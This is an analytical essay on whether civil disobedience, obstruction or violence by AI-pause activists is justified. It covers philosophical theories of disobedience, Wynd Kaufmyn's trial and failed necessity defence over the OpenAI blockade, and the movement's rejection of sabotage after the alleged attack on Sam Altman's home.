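Public rules are weaker for AI than for nuclear power, whichever probability is right. The builders of the Wyhl nuclear plant needed a licence, and the neighbours could challenge it in court. American companies need no such licence for a training run. The best version of the argument is therefore that nobody with the authority to accept this risk on the public's behalf has done so. A government could answer this procedural objection by licensing training runs, which would not necessarily stop them.

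A pause would also affect people who have not consented to it. Patients might die waiting for treatments that AI would have found sooner. Many philosophers think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to help them, and on that view these patients have a weaker complaint than people endangered by AI. But a protester whose argument relies on consent cannot ignore their complaint.

Climate activists have invoked the threat of human extinction for years, and McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, examines whether they are justified in doing so. He considers the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that people would struggle to find their lives meaningful if they knew humanity would end soon after them. If so, a threat of extinction might harm people already alive, well before any disaster. But young people who are anxious about the climate have mostly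 not become apathetic, as Scheffler predicts, so McLaughlin doubts that this idea explains much.

He finds it more promising to argue that the size of a threat affects what people may do about it, but he warns that appealing to extinction to defend militant protest "can look like a blank cheque". If human survival is infinitely valuable, any chance of saving it, however tiny, outweighs any harm, so the argument justifies every tactic equally. Some climate writers have used such reasoning to defend damaging property. An argument from extinction is useful only if it includes how much a particular protest would reduce the risk. The direct reduction from the sit-ins so far is close to zero.

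### The democratic objection

Even if the risk from training runs is unjust, protesters have to explain why a few dozen people may act against an arrangement that elected governments permit. Markovits writes that disobedience in a democracy "carries a taint of autocracy", because protesters may be forcing their own preferences on everyone else. Good motives don't settle this objection, since well-meaning people can also overstep their authority.

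Rawls and Dworkin answer that a majority may not take away a minority's basic rights, so people who resist a law that does so are not usurping any power that the majority legitimately had. This argument worked for the civil rights movement, but it is less convincing for AI because governments often accept risks on their citizens' behalf. Markovits thinks that putting nuclear missiles in Europe, though perhaps reckless, was probably within a democratic government's authority. A legislature that openly debated superintelligence and chose to allow it might have similar authority.

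Markovits offers a different defence for such cases. Democracies could not settle anything without procedures that make decisions hard to reverse. He compares this to a person who decides to eat out and stops thinking about the cost. That is usually sensible, but sometimes she needs to see an expensive dining room before she reconsiders. In politics, a faction can exploit these procedures, as southern Democrats did when they used a congressional committee to keep civil rights bills from a vote for years. A policy can also drift until it no longer resembles anything citizens chose. Markovits calls the result a democratic deficit, and he thinks disobedience can correct it by shocking the public into reconsidering the question.

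A democratic deficit typically exists when an option has significant public support but no major party adopts it, the mainstream press ignores it, and lawful protest makes no difference. Losing a vote does not count as a deficit, nor does a poll showing that most people want a change. Markovits adds that the argument is stronger in the United States than in Britain, because American institutions make it harder to change the law.

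AI development fits his account of drift better than the missiles did, because governments decided to deploy the missiles. No legislature decided that private companies should try to build superintelligence. The companies are doing so under property and contract laws that are much older than the idea of superintelligence.

The rest of the test is harder to pass. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* cites a September 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI, and concludes that OpenAI and the government "disregard the will of the people". Markovits would want more than a poll. In 2024 Stop AI could reasonably have said that the press and politicians were ignoring the question. By late 2026 reporters were covering calls to ban RSI, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed AI safety measures, and Amodei himself wanted legislation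 to slow every frontier company. This justification for breaking the law weakens as a democracy discusses a question more, even if the discussion goes badly for the protesters.

Markovits also thinks the protesters should aim to reopen a question, and that it may be a mistake for them to insist on a particular answer. A sit-in for a congressional vote on whether anyone may build superintelligence would fit this view well, but Stop AI's campaign for a permanent ban and the destruction of existing models would not.

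### Acting from conviction

Kimberley Brownlee, a Canadian philosopher, puts more weight on the protesters' sincerity. In *Expert Report*, written for the trial of two climate activists in British Columbia, Brownlee (2023) describes civil disobedience as a conscientious and communicative breach of the law, meant to bring about change by persuasion and without coercion. To be morally justified, she says, it must have a just cause, be a last resort, and do no more than the cause requires.

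She too thinks that disobedience can help democracy. The people with the most money and the most to gain from the status quo usually have "the largest microphones", and breaking the law can help others be heard. That contrast fits Anthropic and Stop AI fairly well. But a group of former insiders was heard at the lawful rally on the same day, so a lack of money doesn't always mean a lack of attention.

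Brownlee also separates justifying an act from excusing the person who did it. Drawing on the legal scholar Jeremy Horder, she argues that a deep conviction can excuse some nonviolent law-breaking. Civil disobedients have a better claim to this excuse than people who quietly refuse to comply, because they act openly and accept the risks. The excuse doesn't require the protesters to be right. A judge who thinks extinction very unlikely could still accept that Reichstadter believes the threat is real, since he has fasted for 30 days and been arrested over it.

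The excuse of sincere conviction bears on how harshly other people should judge Reichstadter, but it doesn't help him or other activists decide whether they ought to sit in the doorway. People sincerely believe many false things, including that vaccines are a plot, and some are willing to go to jail for them.

### When disobedience is not civil

The philosopher Candice Delmas thinks too much effort goes into proving that admired law-breakers were civil. In the usual understanding, civil disobedients act publicly, nonviolently and respectfully, and don't evade the law. Edward Snowden leaked secret documents and fled the country, and the British suffragettes smashed shop windows and burned post boxes. Delmas calls such acts uncivil disobedience, her term for principled law-breaking that lacks at least one of these features. She would rather admit that such acts are uncivil and ask whether they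 are right.

The philosopher Candice Delmas argues that uncivil disobedience is sometimes justified. The principles that philosophers use to explain why people should obey the law, she says, can also give them a duty to resist injustice. One of her examples is the peace activists who secretly broke into an FBI office and leaked its files to reporters. The leak strengthened the rule of law by exposing an unconstitutional programme against political groups and helping to end it. Delmas does not defend uncivil disobedience in general, and says that each tactic must be justified in its own circumstances. The political theorist William Scheuerman objects that the category is too mixed to be useful, since it contains whistleblowers, rioters and vigilantes.

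Delmas includes hunger strikes because she counts harm to oneself and coercion as departures from nonviolence, even though a hunger striker may look gentler than someone who blocks a door. Besides making an argument, a striker who will starve unless the company gives in forces it to choose between yielding and being blamed for a death. That pressure would be just as strong if the demand were absurd.

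The fasts outside Anthropic only partly fit her category, because fasting on a pavement doesn't break the law. Callender's fast is also less coercive than it could be, because he has set health limits and would stop in return for a warning label.

McLaughlin points out that even Rawls requires civility only in a nearly just society, and he doubts that the countries most responsible for climate change qualify. Pause advocates could say the same of countries that let companies risk human extinction. Rawls's restrictions would then not apply to them, but they would also be giving up on the political system that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US lobbies.

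### What openness, nonviolence and punishment add

Rawls values openness, nonviolence and acceptance of the legal consequences because they show that protesters are sincere and still respect the law. King similarly wants people who break an unjust law to do it "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". Protesters can accept the penalty without agreeing that they deserve it, and Rawls allows them to contest the charge in court. Wynd Kaufmyn could therefore fight her trespassing case over the OpenAI blockade and still meet Rawls's standard.

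These restraints are also useful when the protesters may be wrong. If Stop AI's members sit in a doorway, the police can remove them, a jury can judge them and the company can reopen the same afternoon, so the public still has the final say. Secret or destructive action removes that control because it is over before anyone can object. The less certain people are that a danger is real, the more they should prefer acts that others can undo.

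Not everyone accepts the whole list. Brownlee doesn't require protesters to warn the authorities beforehand, because the police would often stop them. Robin Celikates, who sees disobedience as a form of democratic power, argues that protesters often need to plan in secret and that masks can protect them. According to McLaughlin, the ecologist Andreas Malm thinks protesters no longer need to submit to punishment, because a ruling order that "destroys the foundations of life" deserves no loyalty.

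Malm's argument is a poor fit for pause advocates. They want governments to enforce a ban against some of the richest companies in the world, whose owners would think it mistaken and perhaps disastrous. A pause would work only if those owners obeyed a law they disagreed with, and a movement that told everyone to follow their own judgement about catastrophe would weaken the habit of obeying such laws.

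### Can obstruction be coercive and still justified?

Nonviolent obstruction can still be coercive, and Rawls excludes it from civil disobedience for that reason. He says that interfering with other people's liberties makes the message harder to hear, and that civil disobedience may "warn and admonish" but is not itself a threat. Brownlee also excludes coercion. Markovits permits coercion where a government is violating basic rights, so the case for obstructing training runs depends heavily on whether imposing a risk of extinction counts as such a violation.

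King meant the merchants of Birmingham to lose money, but he used that pressure to get them to negotiate after they had broken a promise. One way to tell whether protesters are using pressure as he did is to ask what would make them go home. If they would leave in return for a meeting with the chief executive or a public hearing, they are following King, but if they will leave only when the company stops its work, they are trying to decide the matter themselves.

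Stop AI describes its blockades as a signal to worried members of the public that they can speak out, but it also hoped that a court victory would leave it free to "keep blocking OpenAI's entrances until they stop causing increasing harms". So far its obstructions have been too short to force any change, and they make more sense as a signal.

A real siege would need a justification closer to self-defence or the defence of others. Somebody who stands in front of a lorry to stop it from hitting a crowd doesn't need to appeal to the majority first, but does need good reason to think that the lorry is about to hit people, that standing there will stop it, and that shouting would not. Even if Stop AI is right about superintelligence, blockading an office would not stop the danger, because the chips are somewhere else and other companies would carry on. A blockade that could stop every frontier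 company would be much easier to defend on this ground, although it would also be much harder to reconcile with democracy.

In *Emergency action*, Rupert Read, a philosopher and former Extinction Rebellion spokesman, takes it as settled that the climate crisis gives people the right to disobey the law, partly because unborn generations can't vote. But he denies that they have a duty to use that right. He thinks their duty is to do whatever would be most effective, and he no longer thinks that means blocking roads in Britain. In a 2023 YouGov poll he cites, only 17% of adults, and 21% of those aged 18 to 24, had a positive view of Just Stop Oil. He doubts that activists can claim to act in solidarity with young people who mostly dislike what they do.

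After leaving Extinction Rebellion, Read helped to found the Climate Majority Project, which asks people what they are best placed to contribute. For an engineer at a frontier company, that may be refusing to do the work, an option most of the protesters in Anthropic's doorway did not have.

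## Do courts excuse protesters who say they are preventing a catastrophe?

Courts rarely excuse protesters who say they broke the law to prevent a catastrophe. These defendants usually argue necessity, which means claiming that they acted to prevent an imminent harm worse than the offence and that nothing lawful would have stopped it. Before its first blockade, Stop AI planned to use this defence, and in 2026 one of its organisers, Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco.

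### What a defendant has to prove

California judges explain the defence to juries in standard words, set out in the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). Defendants must prove that:

1. they acted "in an emergency to prevent a significant bodily harm or evil" to themselves or someone else;
2. they had "no adequate legal alternative";
3. their acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided;
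4. they actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
5. a reasonable person would have believed so too;
6. they did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The defendant has to show that each of the six elements is more likely than not true. That is a lower standard than the prosecution's, proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a defendant who falls short on one element loses. Because the standard applies to the elements and not to the catastrophe itself, a juror would have to think there was probably an emergency, but not that AI will probably kill everyone.

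Jurors consider necessity only if the judge first finds substantial evidence for the defence, meaning evidence that would be enough for a reasonable jury if believed. Federal courts on the west coast have a similar rule, and the Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)* requires evidence for every element of the defence.

The necessity defence suits people in a sudden or desperate situation better than it suits campaigners. One California court held that a homeless man could argue necessity after he broke a ban on sleeping in parks, because he had nowhere lawful to sleep. Another refused the defence to demonstrators at an abortion clinic because they were interfering with other people's constitutional rights.

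### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years and had been jailed briefly for earlier protests, including some against nuclear weapons. Prosecutors charged her with four misdemeanours over the February 2025 blockade of OpenAI: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. She and her co-defendants, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, readily admitted that they had stopped OpenAI's business, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. They wanted a trial to publicise their cause.

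They also wanted Sam Altman as a witness. In November 2025 an investigator from the city's Public Defender's Office tried to hand him a subpoena onstage at a theatre. The office had already tried to deliver it at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's website, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. Altman's lawyers fought the subpoena, and the court quashed it in December. Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it when her trial began, but no report of the trial mentions him testifying. His testimony might have added little, because the remark of his that she quoted outside court, that the worst case is "lights out for all of us", was already public.

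Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known AI researchers, testified for Kaufmyn's defence about how hard it is to guarantee that future AI systems will be safe. On 30 April 2026, a federal judge had told lawyers that Russell could not discuss extinction when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Kaufmyn's whole defence rested on the danger of AI, but that danger was a distraction in Musk's case, which was about whether OpenAI had broken its promise to remain a nonprofit.

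The San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June that the jury had convicted her on all four counts. David Krueger, who supported her, said that the jury had rejected the necessity defence, according to NDTV. This suggests that the judge probably let the jurors consider the defence, which is further than most protesters get. The District Attorney's announcement doesn't mention necessity, but Russell's testimony also suggests that the jurors considered it, because the safety of future AI has little to do with whether somebody trespassed.

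Afterwards the judge, Michael Begert, dismissed the count of interfering with a business. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* quotes Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, as saying he did so "because of first amendment issues". The First Amendment protects free speech, so the dismissal did not mean that he accepted the necessity defense. The other three convictions stood.

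Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. Begert sentenced her to 14, which came to seven because each day served counted as two, and she began serving them on 14 August. She also had to pay fines and fees, or do 128 hours of community service instead, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, although from 20 yards Kaufmyn could still hold up a sign that staff could read.

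No outlet has reported a verdict on the other two, Reichstadter and Kirchner, and the charges against them remain accusations. Police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI on 4 December 2025 for allegedly breaching a similar order, and he was being held without bond the next day. He was free by the time Kaufmyn's trial started, and joined the sit-in at Anthropic in November 2026. Kirchner missed a hearing on 21 November 2025, so a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Nobody in Stop AI had seen him since, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

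### Was there an emergency?

The emergency is probably the hardest element for AI protesters to prove. On 30 April, less than six weeks before Kaufmyn's verdict was announced, California appeal judges ruled on a similar problem in the case of Wayne Hsiung, a lawyer who co-founded the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere. In 2018 and 2019 he and hundreds of others went to an egg farm and a duck farm in Sonoma County, where activists entered barns and took birds they believed were suffering. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiracy and two counts of trespass, and he served about half of a 90-day sentence.

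The appeal court upheld the trial judge's refusal to let Hsiung argue necessity. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, by the lawyer Simpson (2026), explains that the judges pointed to the preparations. The activists had taken legal advice, hired a vet to assess their footage and trained teams for different tasks, and both actions took place during or just before an animal rights conference. Presiding Justice Teri Jackson wrote that this "simply cannot be characterized as a response to an unforeseen situation".

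Stop AI would have the same difficulty. In October 2024 it announced the date and hour of a planned blockade and said its members intended to get arrested and plead necessity. Martin Luther King asked protesters to plan carefully, and a group that plans is less likely to hurt anyone. But for a court deciding whether there was an emergency, planning is evidence that the protesters had time to do something else.

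Before the trial Kaufmyn said there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". The instruction's notes require the harm to be in the immediate future, and appeal courts have required a "significant and imminent evil", a phrase that Alexi's *What is the test for the defense of necessity?* quotes from a 2014 case. Three years is not imminent in any ordinary sense. The jurors had to judge her belief as it was on the day of the blockade, but they almost certainly noticed that superintelligence had not killed anyone by the time of their verdict, more than 15 months later.

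Pause advocates could borrow an argument from Hsiung's supporters. According to *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026), Christopher Berry of the Nonhuman Rights Project argues that cruelty can be ongoing and still be an emergency if every lawful avenue has failed and the police refuse to act. Krueger said something similar about AI on the first day of Kaufmyn's trial, when he told supporters that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". On this view, the harm to be prevented is the risk itself, which people already face. But the hens were already sick, and a court that would not call their condition an emergency is unlikely to treat the risk of something that hasn't happened as one.

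The requirement that harm be imminent makes sense for most dangers. If a harm is years away, legislators and regulators have time to deal with it, and private citizens shouldn't take over. Superintelligence might be an exception, because the last chance to stop it could come well before anyone gets hurt. Reichstadter compares the situation to being pushed towards a cliff when "no one knows how close that edge is". But a jury can't convict or acquit protesters based on how close the danger was if nobody knows, and his reasoning would excuse a blockade on any day.

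### Was there a lawful alternative?

The police told Kaufmyn she could keep protesting from the pavement. That was an adequate alternative if she wanted to be heard, but not if she wanted to stop OpenAI's work.

She had other alternatives too. After her conviction she said Stop AI was turning its attention from the companies to the legislators at City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She is right that legislators have the authority, but a prosecutor would say that going to them was the lawful route she should have taken first.

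The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Pettway CA3* repeats an older rule that a person facing imminent peril may act if there is no time to go to the authorities or if doing so "would be futile". But judges can be strict about futility. The judges in Hsiung's case noted that he had not used a state law that lets private citizens seek official action over animal cruelty. He and his colleagues had already taken their concerns to the district attorney and the sheriff, who did nothing, so it is not obvious that another complaint would have helped.

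Nobody can make that kind of complaint about a training run, because no California official has the job of approving one. This helps an AI protester a little. If the state started licensing training runs, the defence would probably weaken, because courts won't accept necessity when the legislature has already decided how to handle the harm. LexPlug's *People v. Youngblood* describes how a woman who kept 92 cats in a small trailer lost her necessity defence for that reason.

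Washington state's necessity defence is broader because it has no separate requirement of an emergency. It applies if defendants reasonably believed the crime was necessary to avoid or reduce a harm, the threatened harm was greater than the one the crime caused, they did not bring it about, and they had no reasonable legal alternative. Kenneth Ward, a climate activist, broke into a pipeline facility and shut off the flow of Canadian oil to refineries in the state. The trial judge excluded his evidence of necessity, and a jury convicted him of burglary. In 2019 the state's Court of Appeals reversed the conviction because the exclusion had violated his constitutional right to present a defence, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *State v. Ward*.

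Another panel of the same court disagreed in the case of George Taylor, a minister who had stood on railway tracks to protest against trains carrying oil and coal. It held that he could not argue necessity because there are always reasonable legal alternatives. The Washington Supreme Court settled the conflict in Taylor's favour in *State v. Spokane County Dist. Court & Reverend George Taylor* (2021). A defendant in Washington can therefore try to show that years of lawful effort achieved nothing, and leave the jury to decide whether that is enough. Ward and Taylor won the right to argue necessity, but the rulings did not decide whether the defence should succeed.

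Ward also had an argument that Kaufmyn lacked. The oil stopped flowing when he acted, so he could at least say that he had prevented some of the harm he feared. Russell could tell the jury that superintelligence was dangerous, but he could hardly tell them that padlocking an office already closed for the weekend reduced the danger. The fifth element requires that a reasonable person would believe the act was necessary to prevent the harm, not only that the harm was real.

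The remaining elements are easier to meet. Few people doubt that Kaufmyn meant what she said. The District Attorney accused the protesters of endangering public safety, but chaining a door is far less dangerous than human extinction. Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, did not contribute to the emergency, but a former engineer who joined a blockade after years of training frontier models might have trouble meeting that requirement.

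### An honest mistake

Hsiung's appeal partly succeeded. The judges overturned his convictions for conspiracy and for trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, because the jury should have been allowed to consider whether he honestly but wrongly thought necessity made his actions legal. He had asked for legal opinions beforehand, and a law professor and a former prosecutor had told him his plan was lawful.

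The ruling could matter to Stop AI because Kaufmyn's convictions include the same kind of trespass. Before he chained OpenAI's door, Reichstadter announced through a bullhorn that "we have the right of necessity". A lawyer might offer that as evidence of an honest mistake, but it is weaker evidence than a written opinion from a law professor. The ruling also doesn't help someone whose only offence is refusing to leave private property. That offence requires no special intent and can mean up to six months in jail, and Hsiung's own conviction for it stood.

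The ruling may not last, because both sides have asked the California Supreme Court to review it. The attorney general complains that "a belief in necessity is now a defense" for people who knowingly break the law, while Hsiung wants the court to accept necessity itself as a defense.

### What an acquittal would have achieved

Stop AI hoped that winning in court with a necessity defence would let it keep blocking OpenAI's doors. A former appellate law clerk who replied to its announcement online explained that a jury's verdict binds no other court, so prosecutors could charge protesters over the next blockade and another jury could convict them. The police could still remove the protesters, and OpenAI could sue them. One of Stop AI's organisers replied that he had doubted the idea too.

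Binding rulings come from appeals, and prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, so a protester can set a precedent by appealing a conviction but not by winning at trial. Ward was able to change the law in Washington only because a jury had convicted him and he appealed. An appeal can also fail, as Hsiung's did on necessity, and that makes the defense harder for later protesters to use.

Acquittals can still discourage prosecutors or encourage other activists. After an English jury cleared five people who had taken beagles from a breeder supplying laboratories, the UK Human Rights Blog's *Activists cleared of “burglary” after rescuing beagle puppies bred for laboratory testing* (2026) noted that such verdicts set no precedent but seemed to form a pattern. Prosecutors can also avoid the risk of a jury acquittal by reducing the charges. In a 2018 Boston case, activists who had blocked a gas pipeline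 spent a year and a half preparing a climate necessity defence for a jury. Shortly before the trial, prosecutors reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, which have no jury (Common Dreams, 2018). Judge Mary Ann Driscoll let each defendant explain their reasons and found them not responsible.

Another Massachusetts judge did the same in December 2025 for four people who had protested in the lobby of the weapons maker L3Harris and argued necessity, according to *L3Harris Protesters Found Innocent of Law-Breaking* (Mottern, 2025). Such cases are easier to win when the charges are minor, and a ruling that excuses one protest does not give anyone permission to repeat it every day.

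### The verdict and the moral question

Kaufmyn was surprised that the jury convicted her after hearing Russell testify. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called the verdict a "resounding message" that protesters may not endanger the public as a means to an end. Both read too much into it. Jurors don't give reasons, and this jury could have believed all of Russell's testimony and still thought Kaufmyn should have moved to the pavement.

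Some of what they had to decide overlaps with the moral conditions for civil disobedience, especially last resort and reasonable belief. But the necessity defense covers only action meant to prevent the harm directly. A protester who wants to persuade the majority is relying on voters and legislators to act later, which is a lawful way of averting the harm, so even a protest that Rawls would approve of will normally fail the legal test. King went to jail in Birmingham, and few people now think that counts against him. The verdict is therefore weak evidence against Stop AI's claim that it was stopping an imminent threat, and it provides very little evidence about whether the sit-in was a justified way to be heard.

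An acquittal would have been just as hard to interpret. In an English case against activists who had targeted a factory part-owned by an arms company, the judge let the jury consider two defences, necessity and protection of property. The jury acquitted them, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Jury acquits Palestine Action activists on defences of Necessity*, but nobody outside the jury room knows which defence the jurors accepted, or whether they simply sympathised with the activists.

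Krueger said Kaufmyn could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks broke the segregation rule she was protesting, whereas Kaufmyn doesn't object to trespass law, so the comparison fits Kaufmyn's willingness to be punished better than it fits what she did. The punishment did get her more press coverage. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the press conference on the first day of her trial, but when she went to jail for a week, the Guardian and news sites in Britain and India covered it.

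## Why do most pause advocates reject sabotage and violence?

Most pause advocates reject sabotage and violence because they think both are wrong and wouldn't stop AI development. Some of their critics find this hard to believe, arguing that anyone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would already be using force.

### The charge of inconsistency

Most people accept that a person may use force against a killer, without winning a vote first, if nothing milder will stop him. Pause advocates say AI companies may soon kill everyone alive, and some liken the companies to killers. On the first day of Wynd Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger compared them to a gunman, and a critic could fairly have asked why Krueger was making a speech instead of trying to take the gun away. On this argument, pause advocates either don't believe their own warnings or are hiding what follows from them.

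Some critics conclude that nobody needs to listen to such people. Others conclude the belief that superintelligence would kill everyone is too dangerous to spread, or even that it must be false. Eliezer Yudkowsky mocks the last inference in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he published in April 2026 after an attack on Sam Altman's home. Whether the belief is true depends on how a superintelligence would behave, not on whether a violent person might make use of the belief.

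He replies that the main charge leaves out a premise, which is that a threat justifies force only if the force would help to remove it. He thinks private violence can't stop superintelligence, just as killing puppies can't cure a child's terminal cancer, however certain the parents are of the diagnosis.

One reader objected that this comparison would not persuade anyone tempted by violence, because nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas Altman is plainly involved in AI development. The reader suggested imagining a parent who attacks cigarette smokers instead. That comparison is fairer because smoking does cause cancer, and the attack would still do nothing for the child.

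Sincere belief in a terrible wrong rarely leads to violence in other movements either. Many people believe that abortion kills a child, but very few of them have ever attacked a clinic, and it would be odd to conclude that the rest are lying. Yudkowsky points out that people who feared nuclear war in 1945 didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to show how frightened they were. Pause advocates can also show their sincerity by accepting hardship themselves, as Guido Reichstadter and Elliot Callender did by fasting.

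If futility were the only objection to violence, violence would be right whenever it worked. When people put this to Yudkowsky, he denied having said that futility was the only objection and pointed them to an older essay. In it, he argues that people shouldn't trust their own reasoning that a harmful act serves the common good, because they are too good at persuading themselves of this. He says he leads with futility because a moral argument wouldn't move some readers.

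In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI calls the attacks on Altman "morally wrong" and says it avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would serve its goals. A group that holds this view has no reason to accept violence even if it starts to look effective.

### Force under law

Yudkowsky is not a pacifist, and he admits that the ban he wants would rest on force, as all laws do. People who refuse to pay their taxes, and then the fine, end up in prison. But in a well-run country, state force is predictable and avoidable because it comes from a short list of authorities whose rules people can learn, and anyone who follows the rules can expect to be left alone. People can't predict or avoid private violence in the same way, because they don't know who the next attacker will be or what would satisfy him. He therefore thinks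 people are right to feel safer around someone who calls for a law than around someone who calls for violence in the streets.

The law he proposes is an international treaty under which the countries that signed would gather the specialised chips used to train and run large AI models into a limited number of data centres, and allow their use only under international supervision. He thinks nothing less would work. Cities can make their own rules about cigarette smoke because it harms only people nearby, but a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere.

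Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to companies and individuals. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it no longer needed. This is the most sweeping form of the substitution argument, and it goes slightly too far, because stopping the leading company could gain some time, up to the length of its lead. One reader distinguished the claim that individual violence doesn't help at all from the claim that it helps less than peaceful action. Yudkowsky needs only the second claim, which is much easier to defend.

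Only part of his argument applies to nonviolent obstruction. Substitution is as much of a problem for a blockade meant to stop a company's work as for an attack on the company. But few people fear for their lives because of a sit-in, so his point about unpredictable violence doesn't count against one.

Yudkowsky's best-known remark about force also concerned governments. In a 2023 article for TIME, he wrote that countries enforcing a ban should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing a last resort for states, after diplomacy had failed, against somebody breaking a ban that already held elsewhere. He was not telling individuals to attack a data centre in their own country while all the others kept running, though some opponents have quoted him as calling for people to bomb data centres, or to use nuclear weapons on them.

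He says he spelled this out because wars often begin when one government misjudges what another will do. Signatories are less likely to have to act if everyone knows they are serious. He also rules out nuclear weapons. In an earlier interview he had imagined a treaty that the United States and China would enforce with them, but he apologised and withdrew the remark when a reader reminded him of it.

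A reasonable objection is that such a treaty might start a war. Yudkowsky, discussing a secret North Korean data centre, says he doesn't think North Korea would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons. If he is wrong, that is a reason to oppose his treaty, but it doesn't make him an advocate of private attacks. Krueger also defends enforcement by states and finds it hard to think of a more legitimate use of force than a government preventing everyone's death.

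Another reader questioned whether the right line is between states and private citizens. In the English Civil War, Parliament fought Charles I in the name of laws that he was breaking, and many states use force arbitrarily. This is a good objection to the general principle, but it does little to justify a lone attacker, who follows no rules that anyone else could learn.

### Sam Kirchner and the attack on Altman's home

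Pause advocates had to answer for two incidents within five months. In the first, Stop AI expelled co-founder Sam Kirchner in November 2025 after he allegedly struck its new leader. According to City Journal, the group said he had wanted its money to buy a weapon, and that members feared he would use it on employees of AI companies.

He then disappeared. Goldman reports that on 21 November callers told police he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and that the company told its staff to shelter in place. According to City Journal, it was unclear whether the man making threats near one of the offices was Kirchner. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, but it warned the police and the companies' security teams. Krueger also called the companies to warn them. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, and no court has ruled on any of these allegations.

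On 10 April 2026, somebody threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors also accuse him of threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters that morning. According to court documents cited in SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), he was carrying a text about humanity's "impending extinction" that was hostile to the heads of AI companies.

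He faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard, and two federal charges. None has been proven, and he pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to Courthouse News. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes his public defender as calling the case "a property crime at best", in which nobody was hurt. The judge at his first appearance considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a hearing on 8 July set a date for the preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial.

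PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member, though he had contacted both. PauseAI told Goldman that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and he stopped posting there.

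### What violence would cost the movement

Krueger joined other advocates in denouncing the attack on Altman's home and argued that violence would backfire. Critics would use it to discredit the movement, and governments would use it to justify cracking down on dissent. Governments would also start to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation much harder.

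That last drawback may be the largest, since most pause advocates want a treaty. Inspectors could check compliance only if governments let foreigners see what their companies were doing. A government that feared attacks on its AI companies would have a reason to hide their work and perhaps to put the armed forces in charge of protecting it. An attack that delayed a company by a few weeks could therefore delay a pause by years.

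The evidence that violence loses public support is weaker than advocates sometimes suggest. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed the research thought there was an 80% chance that violent protest doesn't work, but only a 40% chance that it backfires. In laboratory experiments the reader cited, news stories about nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation. Stories about violent protest lowered support slightly, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

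Another reader suspected that researchers avoid publishing results in favour of violence, and that successful violent movements later play down their violence. These are fair doubts about the history. But the experiments measured only how people felt about a cause after reading about a protest. They didn't measure repression or secrecy, the harms that would matter most for a treaty. Krueger doesn't rely heavily on Erica Chenoweth's comparison of violent and nonviolent campaigns, because it dealt with independence and regime change. He would expect nonviolence to matter even more for a movement that wants a particular policy.

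Krueger counts attacks on property, and so most sabotage, as violence. He recognises the case for a narrower definition, since people need a word for the more serious act of hurting somebody. But many people already use the wider one, and a movement the public sees as violent can't repair the damage by arguing about a definition. Attacks on property can also escalate, because the law often lets owners use proportionate force to defend what they own. And they can hurt people by accident, as arson easily does. Krueger defines violence by the use of force, so he wouldn't call graffiti violent.

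He points to environmentalism as a warning. Nearly all environmentalists have been peaceful, and those who weren't mostly attacked property, but a few such attacks made "ecoterrorist" a common word. The philosopher Dylan Manson, who defends some environmental sabotage, thinks governments make matters worse by using that label. Treating people who damage machines like people who bomb civilians weakens the charge of terrorism, and activists who expect to be punished as terrorists anyway may decide to do something closer to terrorism.

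Manson and Krueger are answering different questions. Wrecking an empty machine is much less serious than attacking a person, whatever the public calls it, but a pause group still has to plan for what the public will call it. The defence lawyer's label, "a property crime", also does little to settle how serious an act is when the property is somebody's home.

### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

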